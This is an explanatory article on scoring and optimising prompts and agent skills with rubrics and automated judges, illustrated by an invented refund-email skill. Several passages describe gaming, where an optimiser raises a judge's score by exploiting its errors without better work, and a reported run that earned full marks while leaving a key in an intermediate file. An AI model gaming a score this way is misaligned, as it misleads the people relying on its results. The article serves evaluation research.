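# Optimising prompts and agent skills against rubrics scored by automated judges

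## Prompts, skills, rubrics and automated judges

Prompt optimisation means improving prompts by repeatedly scoring and changing them. A prompt is text that sets a task for a language model (an AI system that reads and produces text). People used to improve prompts by hand, trying different wordings, but software now does much of this work. A second language model scores the prompt or the output it produced, and a program rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if the score goes up. A higher score does not necessarily mean that the first model does better work, which is harder to establish.

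Many of these instructions now go to agents. An agent is a language model together with a program, called a harness, that runs the model's actions. The model works over several steps, using tools to do things such as search files, run code or send an email.

### Skills and how an agent loads them

A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic presented the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. A skill is stored as a folder, and the public Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file in it, SKILL.md. This file starts with a short header containing a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The instructions come after the header and can have any layout. The folder can also include scripts, reference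 documents and templates.

At the start, an agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md, and it opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. With this arrangement, called progressive disclosure, an agent can have dozens of skills installed and still have little to read at the start. The description matters a great deal because the agent uses it to decide whether to open the skill. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." Its good example lists what the skill does (extracting text and tables, filling in forms, merging files) and says when to use it.

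If a skill's description is poor, the agent may never read its instructions, however good they are, and even a good description does not work equally well on every model. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill available, and counted how often the model opened it. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32%, given the same descriptions.

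A small invented skill makes such things easier to follow. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers who want their money back, and the support manager writes this:

```
---
name: refund-emails
description: Drafts replies to customers who ask for a refund.
  Use when an email asks for money back or disputes a charge.
---
1. Check the order date before you answer.
2. Never promise a refund over £200.
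3. Keep the reply under 120 words.
4. Cite the clause of the refund policy that applies.
```

The four rules differ considerably in how they can be checked. A program that counts words can check rule 3. Rule 4 needs a reader who knows the policy, since an agent can easily cite the wrong clause number. Rule 2 is a prohibition, and if most orders cost less than £200, most replies will comply with it by accident. Rule 1 needs a log of the agent's actions, because the finished email may not show whether the agent looked up the order.

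### Rubrics, judges and optimisers

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a rule for combining the verdicts into a score. The simplest rubric for the refund skill would ask one yes-or-no question per rule and give a point for each yes. Published rubrics tend to be longer. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) used two rubrics for each task and hid both from the agent. One covered whether the agent reached the goal, and the other covered whether it followed its instructions. In the paper's example, the goal rubric has twelve items sharing 100 points.

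An automated judge is a language model that applies a rubric and returns a score or verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the idea, describes three ways to use one: the judge can pick the better of two answers, grade a single answer on its own, or grade it with a reference solution available. Someone also has to decide how strict the judge should be. Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills* gives the example of the criterion "includes a summary" and an output with one vague sentence under the heading "Summary". This output should fail because it has the label without the substance. Passing it would be an error, and judges are prone to several kinds.

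An optimiser is a program, usually a language model in a loop, that rewrites a prompt or skill to raise its score. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats this rewriting as a search problem, in which the program tries candidate wordings and adapts them according to how they perform. The optimiser needs an acceptance rule, the test a rewrite must pass to replace the current version. The simplest rule is that the new score must be higher than the old one.

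### Why people score instructions

The obvious way to test a skill is to have an agent use it on real tasks, but this takes a lot of time and work. *SkillCT* (2026) identifies the main burdens as building the tasks, setting up the environment in which they run, and running them repeatedly. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the chip maker NVIDIA that tries every task both with and without the skill, so the number of runs is twice the product of skills, agents, tasks and attempts. Testing the single refund skill with three agents, ten test emails and three attempts at each would take 180 runs, which the manager would need to repeat after every edit. In one of NVIDIA's tests, the average time was over four minutes with only one skill installed. By contrast, about fifty rule checks on the text of a skill finish in milliseconds.

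Many tasks also have no answer key. There are many acceptable ways to reply to an annoyed customer, for example, so a program cannot grade a reply just by comparing it with a stored one. People can judge it, but Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly".

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which presents a tool for writing and testing skills, describes most skill authors as experts in their subject who are not engineers and have no way to tell whether an edit helped. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* recommends running a prompt, recording what the agent did, applying a small set of checks, and keeping a score to compare over time, instead of asking "does this feel better?"

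### From labelled tasks to judges

Early methods for automatic prompt search avoided the problem of missing answer keys by using tasks with known answers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, in which a language model saw a few inputs with their correct outputs and proposed instructions that could have produced them. The program then tested each instruction and kept the one that scored best, typically by how often the model gave the correct output. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, in which a model looked at the examples that the current prompt got wrong, described the prompt's flaws in words, and edited the prompt to fix them. Its tasks were classification problems with known labels, such as detecting hate speech or sarcasm.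 *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, in which a model saw earlier prompts with their accuracy and wrote new ones meant to do better.

These experiments also gave a reason not to judge prompts just by reading them. On a set of school-level maths problems, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8% for the prompt "Let's think step by step" and 58.8% for a longer one that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Few readers would have guessed the size or direction of this 13-point gap. Zhou and colleagues had already argued that the only way to measure the quality of an instruction is to have a model carry it out.

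Judges then made it possible to score open-ended work. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Judges also allowed optimisers to work without labels. *REprompt* (2026) describes a method by Xiang and colleagues in which the search is guided only by a judge's pairwise comparisons of the outputs of different prompts. Researchers still use labels where they exist. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) optimised prompts on 100 to 300 labelled examples, using half to find failures and half to choose among the rewritten prompts.

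Anthropic launched agent skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard on 18 December. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and about two million some months later, although the larger figure may include duplicates of skills that appeared in several sources.

### Three things to measure

A document score is a score given to the text of a prompt or skill without running it. For the refund skill, a judge would read the SKILL.md and mark, for example, whether the instructions are specific and the scope is clear. An output score is a judge's score for what the model produced when it followed the skill, in this case the email and perhaps the log of the steps behind it. Task success is whether the work was done, as checked by tests, reference answers or people rather than by the score that the optimiser is trying to raise. *SoK*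 (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives as examples unit tests for code (small programs that test it) and, for work on websites, checks that a form was actually submitted. The shop would want to know whether each customer got the correct refund, or none if none was owed.

These measurements can give different results for the same email. A polite reply of ninety words might cite a clause and offer £60 on an order that the agent never looked up. If the order is two years old and far outside the policy, the shop loses £60, but a judge that sees only the email has little reason to mark the reply down. A reply of 130 words that gives the customer exactly what the policy allows breaks rule 3 but succeeds at the task. Han and colleagues record in their rubrics whether the agent produced the requested result, but they do not count those items towards the score for using the skill.

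Kevin and colleagues report on a public skill for handling transcripts of agents' work. Its document scored 89 out of 100 in a review that skipped the security scan. In a separate test, an agent did a task once with the skill and once without, using material that contained a fake access key. Both runs got full marks for accuracy and for reaching the goal. A check of the working files then found the fake key in an intermediate file from the run with the skill, where the agent had repaired only the final file. A real key would also have remained on the disk, despite the skill's high document score and the run's full marks for output. One pair of runs cannot show how often this happens.

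These comparisons measure skill lift, the difference in an agent's results with and without a skill when everything else stays the same. Skills often raise task success considerably. Li and colleagues wrote pass-or-fail tests for 87 tasks and found that skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness, though results got worse on 13 of the tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all such evidence comes from skills that people picked by hand for the task, which is not how agents ordinarily find them.

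Document scores take far less work to produce than measurements of lift, so it matters whether they track it. Across 62 skills, Kevin and colleagues found almost no relation between the two. The rank correlation with lift was −0.02 for rule checks on the text and −0.03 for a judge's rubric, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no connection. With so few skills, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.27 to 0.23, so a weak link remains possible. Their measure of lift also relied partly on judges. *SkillEval* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong correlation between its own scores and gains in pass rate.

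A team that optimises its instructions has to choose a score to raise, and may be tempted to choose one that is easy to obtain. This is the proxy score, which stands in for the quality people want. If an optimiser raises the refund skill's score from 70 to 90, the increase alone does not show what has improved. The shop may now handle refunds better in general, or only for the emails on which the optimiser worked. To tell these apart, a careful team tests the result on held-out tasks, which are used only for testing and which the optimiser never sees. It is also possible that the skill file reads better to the judge while the agent behaves as it did before. Or the replies may have acquired a habit that the judge overrates, such as citing three clauses where one would do. Raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors, without improving the work, is known as gaming.

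## How a rubric turns an instruction into a score

Suppose the shop's support manager wants a number that rises when the refund skill improves. The manager has to choose a property to score, decide what counts as evidence of it, choose a scale, give each criterion a weight and combine the results. The manager should then compare the scores with people's ratings. Two teams that make these choices differently can disagree about whether the same edit helped.

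*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measurement specification, so changing the rubric creates a different measuring instrument even if the judge model stays the same. In the paper's example, a shop's policy allows 30 days to return electronics, but a fluent reply promises 60. A judge may score this reply highly if its rubric only asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. Both the reply and the judge's score are then wrong, and rewriting the rubric may fix the judge.

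### From a property to criteria

There is no agreed list of what makes a prompt good. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers and blogs and lists 21 properties in six dimensions: communication, cognition, instruction, logic and structure, hallucination (invented claims) and responsibility. Clarity appears under communication as "manner", which is how direct a prompt is and how well it avoids ambiguity and needless complexity. Other properties include politeness, breaking a task into steps, giving examples and telling the model to check its work. A judge rates all of them by reading the prompt, so the ratings are document scores.

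A property needs criteria that a judge can observe. Roy and colleagues check that each criterion measures one behaviour, contains no contradictions, has a clear scope, describes high and low scores concretely, and can be assessed from the material the judge receives. "Handles refunds responsibly" fails most of these checks. "Looked up the order before writing the reply" does much better, provided the judge also receives the agent's log.

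Annotators for *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) wrote two to ten yes-or-no items per task, each covering one requirement. They saw only the instruction, not any answers, so that they could not fit the criteria to an answer they liked. They also included requirements that the instruction only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. *GIM* (2026) also uses negative criteria, which describe things an answer should not do.

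Splitting quality into parts like this gives an analytic rubric, while a holistic rubric gives one overall judgement. An analytic rubric shows which part of an answer failed, but its scores don't necessarily match human ratings better. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared automated judges with human raters on school essays and on answers to instructions. Representative examples and extra context tended to raise agreement, and more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The effect also depended on the judge. When the researchers edited a rubric for how well essays were organised, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human raters rose from 0.50 to 0.54, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.53.

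### Grades and anchors

Yes-or-no verdicts suit a rule such as the 120-word limit, which a reply either meets or breaks. Clarity is more a matter of degree, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists lose some nuance on subjective tasks such as creative writing. Kevin and colleagues ask their judge to give a SKILL.md both a pass-or-fail verdict and a mark from 0 to 10 on each criterion. *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a large library of skills, uses a scale of 1 to 5 and publishes skills that score 3 or more.

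*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement between people and models on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10, though the pattern varied between sets of tasks. Huynh and colleagues get finer scores without a longer scale by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. A judge that puts 60% on a grade of 3 and 40% on a grade of 4 would return 3.4.

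Graded scales need anchors, written descriptions of what a grade means. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives anchors for 10, 7, 4 and 1 and leaves the judge to interpolate the grades between them. For instruction following, an answer earns 7 if it mostly does what the user asked but misses some details or adds minor unnecessary content. Do and colleagues describe each pair of grades, from 1–2 to 9–10, for most of their properties. Some of their anchors are easier to apply than others. A prompt gets 1–2 for its use of examples if it contains none, which anyone can check. A grade of 9–10 for clarity means "exceptionally clear", which mostly restates the grade.

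In that study, anchoring the scale with written grades considerably improved the judge's agreement with three researchers, who had labelled 50 prompts by hand. With a plain 1-to-10 prompt, 15 of the 21 properties had a Cohen's kappa below 0.15 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even with the anchors, the judge marked some properties too generously because it gave credit for things the prompt merely implied, so the researchers told it to count only explicit statements. They designed the judging instructions to match those 50 prompts, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

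Counting only explicit statements makes judging more consistent, but it also rewards a prompt for spelling out things a good model would do anyway. The refund skill could gain marks from a line telling the agent to verify its answer, even if the line changes none of its replies.

### Weights and the combined score

The usual way to combine criteria is a weighted average. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, write it as follows, where each *s* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and each *w* is the weight of that criterion:

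score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

They use a weight of 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue and 1 for polish.

In this example with invented marks, the manager runs two versions of the refund skill on ten test emails each. The table shows how many of each version's ten replies met each rule, so the marks are output scores.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Equal weights | Weights by importance |
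|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the order date first | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Never promises over £200 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays under 120 words | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the right clause | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weighted average** | | | A 8.25, B 8.00 | A 8.11, B 8.56 |

Version A scores higher with equal weights, but version B scores higher if checking the order counts for more than brevity, even though the replies are the same. An optimiser that keeps the higher-scoring version would therefore keep A or B depending on the weights the manager chose. The manager should set the weights before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick weights that favour a preferred version.

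Huynh and colleagues compared essays without weights by using Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. With this method, nobody has to decide how much brevity is worth, but often neither option wins. For example, neither version of the refund skill dominates the other. They also found that conservative ways of combining criteria, such as this one, tended to lower agreement with people.

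Averaging also lets good marks on minor points make up for a serious failure. If a promise over £200 is unacceptable, the manager can specify that any reply containing one fails, whatever else it does well. Judges that give an overall verdict sometimes ignore such conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still preferred it for its better explanation. It is safer to collect a verdict on each criterion and have a program apply the weights, though the individual verdicts can still be wrong.

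Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested three ways of weighting rubric criteria on 350 difficult pairs of answers. A GPT-4o judge picked the better answer 70.0% of the time with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a model, and 73.3% with lower weights for criteria that tend to agree with each other. The three methods ranked in the same order with a second judge and on a much larger set of human preferences. Changing the criteria made a bigger difference than changing the weights. With simpler model-written rubrics, the same judge's accuracy on the 350 pairs ranged from 42.9% to 67.6%.

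Summing scores also assumes that improvements add up. Do and colleagues tested this by making short additions to a prompt for questions on knowledge, reasoning and maths. They used the word "Please", a request to reflect on prior knowledge, a request to check each step, and a promise of $100 for every correct step. One addition often worked better than several. On a test of common sense, "Please" raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 76.0% to 83.5%. Adding the request to reflect lowered it to 79.5%, and also adding the request to check each step lowered it to 75.0%. There were exceptions, such as a test of general knowledge on which those three additions together gave Llama its best result.

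The same sentences mostly hurt o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, whose accuracy fell in 14 of 16 trials with a single addition. The results differ by multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat the sum of 21 property scores as a forecast of accuracy.

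### Who writes the criteria

Experts write much better criteria than models do, at least for hard comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had seven judges compare 1,147 pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with one written by people. GPT-5.1 chose the answer that people preferred 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one. All seven judges agreed with people more often when using the human rubric than when using their own, by 22 to 28 points. The researchers picked pairs in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge, or in which the reasoning had hidden errors, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

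Five methods for generating rubrics with models recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria in human rubrics, and more than half of the items they produced matched no human criterion. One task asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one system to another, which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, but the model's rubric required particular software libraries instead. Under the model's rubric, the honest answer failed and one that falsely claimed to handle every case passed.

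Models write better criteria after seeing sample answers. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% with no rubric, 42.9% with a rubric that a model wrote from the task alone, and 66.8% with one written after the model read sample answers. Zhang and colleagues did not show answers to their human annotators. Both choices are reasonable, because sample answers help a model identify where answers differ but can also lead it to write criteria about their accidental features. A team can reduce this risk by drafting the rubric from one set of answers and testing it on another.

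Fu and colleagues try to fill the gaps by having a model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. One question asked for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The rubric from a single generic evaluator gave credit for listing them all, while the rubric from several roles gave credit for admitting that this was impractical. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method reached 74.8% accuracy on one set of difficult pairs, compared with 67.8% for a single evaluator that also saw a sample answer.

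Many of these rubrics are specific to one task, but they can still be used to compare versions if the criteria stay the same. Fu and colleagues generate a rubric once for each prompt and store it, so every answer to that prompt is scored on the same criteria. Some commercial tools instead write new criteria every time they run. Melnyk and Dai (2026) explain the difficulty with this in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, a post on Google's developer blog. They wanted to know whether a travel-planning agent respected changes that users made mid-conversation. One user switched to dormitory rooms at a particular hostel, and the agent offered its earlier hotel results again. The built-in judge failed it on one of five criteria for this, but the conversation still scored 0.80 because it passed the other four.

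That judge would write different criteria on the next run, so the developers had no stable number to track. They therefore added a fixed rubric with one question, whether the agent had honoured the change. They then added three sentences to the agent's instructions, and the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%. The first figure represents only four simulated conversations, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain, but both figures measure the same thing. An optimiser also needs fixed criteria, because if they change between the old version of a skill and the new one, a higher score may only mean that the new questions were easier.

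### Three faults in construction

Tessl, a company with tools for testing and improving skills, publishes a 100-point checklist for judging whether an agent can spot three common faults in a rubric.

Double counting means that two criteria reward the same thing. In Tessl's example, a programming task gives 15 points for catching display errors and another 15 for using a certain function to catch them, so using the function earns all 30. Tessl's own checklist has a mild form of this problem, since an agent can hardly earn the 10 points for explaining a leaked answer without also earning the 20 for detecting it.

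An upper bound on the judge's error rate from Shen and colleagues explains why repeating a criterion does not help. Suppose each criterion favours the better answer by an average amount μ, with random error of variance σ². The bound falls as the ratio of the squared combined signal to the variance of the combined error rises. With *k* independent criteria of equal weight, this ratio is k²μ² / kσ², or k times μ²/σ². With *k* copies of one criterion, the errors are identical, so the variance of their sum is k²σ² and the ratio is k²μ² / k²σ², the same as for a single criterion. If the rubric also has other criteria, the copies outweigh them.

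Overlap is often less obvious than this. When Do and colleagues had a judge score 969 prompts on 21 properties, 17 of the 210 pairs of properties had a correlation of 0.7 or more. Clarity was correlated with economical wording, logical structure, consistency and the absence of irrelevant material. A plain average of the 21 scores would therefore give extra weight to whatever those five properties have in common.

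Researchers disagree about how much overlap between criteria to remove. Shen and colleagues filter out criteria that substantially repeat others. Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates because, they argue, a concern raised by several roles may be important. An explicit weight seems a better way to record importance, because anyone can see it and change it.

A second fault is a criterion that any answer meets. Tessl's example is five points for "No unrelated changes", which almost any focused solution would earn. In the refund table, both versions have full marks on the £200 rule. If the manager removed that row, version B's lead under the importance weights would grow from 0.44 to 0.67. When more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, Shen and colleagues have a model split it into finer ones. If two answers meet every criterion, the rubric gives the judge no basis for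 choosing between them, and the judge may invent one. Zhang and colleagues report a judge that broke such a tie with a health consideration that was not in the rubric.

Dropping the £200 rule would still be a mistake. Both versions obey it now, but the next rewrite might not. If the rule is a condition that earns no points, it can catch that failure without inflating the score.

The third fault is answer leakage, in which the task gives away what the criteria check. One of Tessl's example tasks names the software library, the section headings and the version number to use, and the criteria check for exactly these. An agent that follows the task gets full marks with or without a skill. The shop would have the same problem if a test email quoted the right clause of the refund policy and the rubric gave points for citing it. Skill lift on that criterion would be close to zero, however good the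 skill. The fix is to remove the detail from the task or drop the criterion.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it comes out the same when nothing relevant has changed. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a judge gives the 60-day refund reply 9 out of 10 every time, the score is reliable but is not a valid measure of correctness.

Roy and colleagues test the reliability of rubrics from six methods in three ways: they compare different judge models, run the same judge again, and reword the rubric without changing its meaning. With Auto-Rubric, which derives criteria from human preferences, repeated runs of one judge disagreed on only 13.9% of pairs, the lowest figure of the six. But agreement between different judges was also the lowest, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. AgentEval, which starts from descriptions of the task, had the best agreement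 between judges, at 0.58, but repeated runs disagreed on 28.1% of pairs. Getting the same score twice from one judge therefore doesn't show that other judges would agree.

Checking whether criteria are valid requires an outside standard, and Roy and colleagues use human preferences. They derived criteria from 1,000 pairs of answers and tested them on 3,000 other pairs. Some criteria distinguished between the answers in a pair but didn't predict which one people preferred. For example, the answers in many pairs may differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. Selecting criteria that favoured the answers people preferred raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

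The selected criteria were less well formed, passing 3.83 of the five design checks on average, down from 4.21. Criteria from another method, AutoRule, passed only 2.12 and still reached 68.2%, so careful wording alone evidently does not make a rubric valid. A rubric also does not always help. With Kimi K2.5 as the judge, the improved criteria reached 70.5% in one set-up, the same as with no rubric. None of the six methods was best on every measure, which also included resistance to answers written to exploit a criterion's wording.

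Preferences are not always the right standard either. Many people would prefer a reply that offers a refund to one that correctly refuses it, and Roy and colleagues exclude hard policy rules from the scope of their method for this reason. The manager needs people who know the refund policy to mark a sample of replies, and can then check whether the judge ranks them in the same order. Huynh and colleagues compare rankings rather than raw marks because judges and people often use a scale differently. A judge whose marks all fall between 7 and 9 may still rank the replies correctly. A correct ranking is enough for an optimiser that only has to pick the better version, but a fixed pass mark, like the 3 out of 5 in *SkillCenter*, requires the marks themselves to be right.

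## Clarity: what is measured and whether it tracks results

Many rubrics for prompts and skills include clarity, but the word covers at least four properties: whether an instruction is easy for people to read, has only one reasonable interpretation, is specific about what it asks for, and leads a model to behave the same way every time. A single score often mixes these. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a judge gives a model's reply one clarity score from 0 ("vague or confusing") to 5 ("straightforward and unambiguous"). It is unclear how to score a reply that is easy to follow but vague. The clarity property in Do and colleagues' list also mixes directness and ambiguity.

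### Four meanings of clarity

Suppose the support manager adds a fifth rule to the refund skill: "Handle errors appropriately." Most people would find this easy to read. But if the order system is down when the agent tries to look up a purchase, the rule allows the agent to try again, guess the date from the customer's email, ask the customer to write back tomorrow, or pass the email to a colleague.

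Readability is how easily a particular reader can take in a text and remember it. According to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), applied research still relies mostly on simple formulas to measure it, although language models often estimate it better. One such formula is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, applied to instruction files for coding agents:

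score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. "Handle errors appropriately" has three words and nine syllables, so it scores about −50, which is extremely difficult. The equally vague "If something goes wrong, do the right thing" scores about 104, the level of a picture book. A rule that tells the agent what to do, "If the order system returns an error, stop and pass the email to a person", scores about 73. Scores for single sentences are unreliable, but the main problem would remain with longer text, because counting syllables cannot show whether a rule tells the agent what to do.

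An instruction can be easy to read and even precise but still have two interpretations. "Never promise a refund over £200" gives an exact figure, but if a customer returns two items that cost £150 each, one reader may apply the limit to each item and another to the whole order. One test is to give several people the rule and a few awkward cases and see whether they make the same decisions.

*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) defines specificity as the number of conditions an answer must meet to be fully correct. A request for four descriptions of a painting with a mountain, a blue sky and a tree is more specific than a request for the three primary colours of light. Conditions can be implicit, so people may count them differently. By this definition, "Handle errors appropriately" adds very little specificity, while the 120-word limit adds one clear condition. More conditions don't necessarily make an instruction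 better. Requiring exactly three commas in every reply would add a condition without improving the replies.

Consistent behaviour depends on the model as well as the instruction, so to measure it the manager would have to run the agent on the same email several times with the order system switched off. A vague rule may do well on this test. If the model tends to ask the customer to write back tomorrow, it may do so ten times out of ten, even if the manager wanted something else.

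| Meaning of clarity | How to check it | "Handle errors appropriately" | "If the order system returns an error, stop and pass the email to a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | Ask readers, or use a formula or a judge | Yes, for most people | Yes |
| One interpretation | Compare several people's decisions on the same cases | No | Mostly, though a missing order may or may not count as an error |
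| Specific | Count the conditions that a correct run must meet | Hardly at all | Yes: one trigger and two actions |
| Consistent behaviour | Run the agent repeatedly | Unknown without a test | Likely, but also needs a test |

A judge can estimate readability, ambiguity and specificity from the SKILL.md alone, which gives a document score. It can only guess at consistency.

### Whether judged clarity predicts accuracy

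In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much clarity scores help predict whether a prompt works. They took questions with known answers on subjects such as sports, logic, law and graduate-level science. For each question, they collected prompts based on five standard templates, prompts that a language model wrote in six styles, and hybrids of the two. This gave 11,530 prompts in total. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, ran each prompt ten times, and a prompt passed if more than half of the answers were correct.

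The researchers then computed eight measures for each prompt and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict which prompts would pass. The table shows how much each measure contributed to the predictions.

| Measure | What it requires | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Query entropy | Repeated answers to the question with no prompt | 30.9% |
| Stability | Repeated answers with the prompt | 20.2% |
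| Negative log-likelihood | The correct answer | 13.0% |
| Mutual information | Repeated answers with and without the prompt | 10.7% |
| Prompt entropy | Repeated answers with the prompt | 7.5% |
| Specificity | A language model's rating | 6.8% |
| Clarity | A language model's rating | 6.1% |
| Coherence | A language model's rating | 4.9% |

Chen and colleagues kept the four measures that contributed more than 10%, so they dropped clarity, specificity and coherence.

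Negative log-likelihood shows how confident the model is in the correct answer. The researchers force the model to produce that answer and record the probability *P* that it gives to each of the answer's *T* tokens, given the question, the prompt and the tokens before it:

NLL = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T) / T

If the model gives every token of the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the score is about 0.11. If it gives each token a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69. Lower is better. Computing the score requires an answer key. The score is also very close to what it helps predict, which is whether the model answers correctly, since a model that gives the right answer a high probability will usually produce it.

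Of the four measures, stability comes closest to a meaning of clarity because it measures consistent behaviour. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stability is 1 minus the average distance between pairs of answers (45 pairs for ten runs).

Mutual information measures how far the prompt narrows the model's answers. It uses entropy, *H*, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and rises as the answers become more varied:

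MI = H(answers without the prompt) − H(answers with the prompt)

Suppose the model, given only the question, answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. If the prompt makes it answer yes nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, even if yes is the wrong answer. Stability doesn't measure correctness either, so a prompt that reliably leads the model to the wrong answer can score well on both.

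Query entropy is the entropy of the answers without any prompt. It describes the question, so it is the same for every prompt tried on that question. A team may use it to spot a hard question, but it cannot help an optimiser choose between two prompts for that question. Query entropy contributed the most, which suggests that many prompts passed or failed mainly because their questions were easy or hard for the model. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the question's difficulty and the model's ability largely limit what a prompt can achieve.

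The low figure is weaker evidence against the importance of clarity than it seems. Clarity was compared with measures of the model's behaviour, one of which uses the answer key. The prompts were also probably all fairly clear, since people had published the templates and a language model had written or smoothed the rest. Clarity therefore probably varied too little to predict much, even if a really confusing prompt would make results much worse. The experiment does suggest that a clarity score adds little when comparing fluent prompts for the same kind of question.

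Because most of the useful measures require many runs, the researchers trained a second model to estimate them from the text of the question and prompt. This evaluator's predictions of whether a prompt would pass were correct for 83.7% of the validation data, which was a fifth of the total. Its accuracy was 79.6% when they trained it on all eight measures instead of four. An older method reached only 69%, even with the true values of the measures.

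The 83.7% accuracy has several limitations. If 70% of the prompts passed, a program that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. If prompts for the same question appeared in both the training and validation data, the evaluator could partly succeed by recognising easy questions. The 50% cut-off also treats a prompt that works 51% of the time like one that always works. Chen and colleagues chose it because a prompt that is right more than half the time will give the right answer if the model answers many times and takes a majority vote. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that acts only once, such as one sending a refund email. All the tasks were questions with checkable answers, so the figure doesn't cover open-ended work or long series of actions.

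The team also built an optimiser that uses the evaluator to decide what to fix. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 70% on legal definitions, from 47% to 52% on medical questions that were not in the evaluator's training data, and from 28% to 29% on graduate-level science. With at most 100 test questions per task, gains of a few points could easily be due to chance. Many of the optimiser's edits would look to a human editor like ordinary improvements in clarity, such as removing conflicting instructions, fixing the answer format, and replacing vague phrases like "answer carefully" with concrete steps. So the study gives a reason to distrust a general clarity score, but not to stop making such edits.

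### How much detail helps

Researchers have tested specificity more directly, because they can write the same request at several levels of detail. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tested 20 open models on 9,142 passages with one to three sentences missing. The shortest prompt contained only the passage and a general request to fill in the blank. A more detailed one also gave the position of the gap and the number of missing sentences, the next put these instructions in a bulleted list, and the most detailed one added examples.

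A judge rated the answers for qualities such as fluency and consistency with the story. The average score rose from 3.70 out of 5 with the shortest prompt to 3.80 with the moderate one, then was 3.78 with the list and 3.64 with the examples. Similarity to the original text followed the same pattern, rising from 0.298 to 0.348 and then falling to 0.295.

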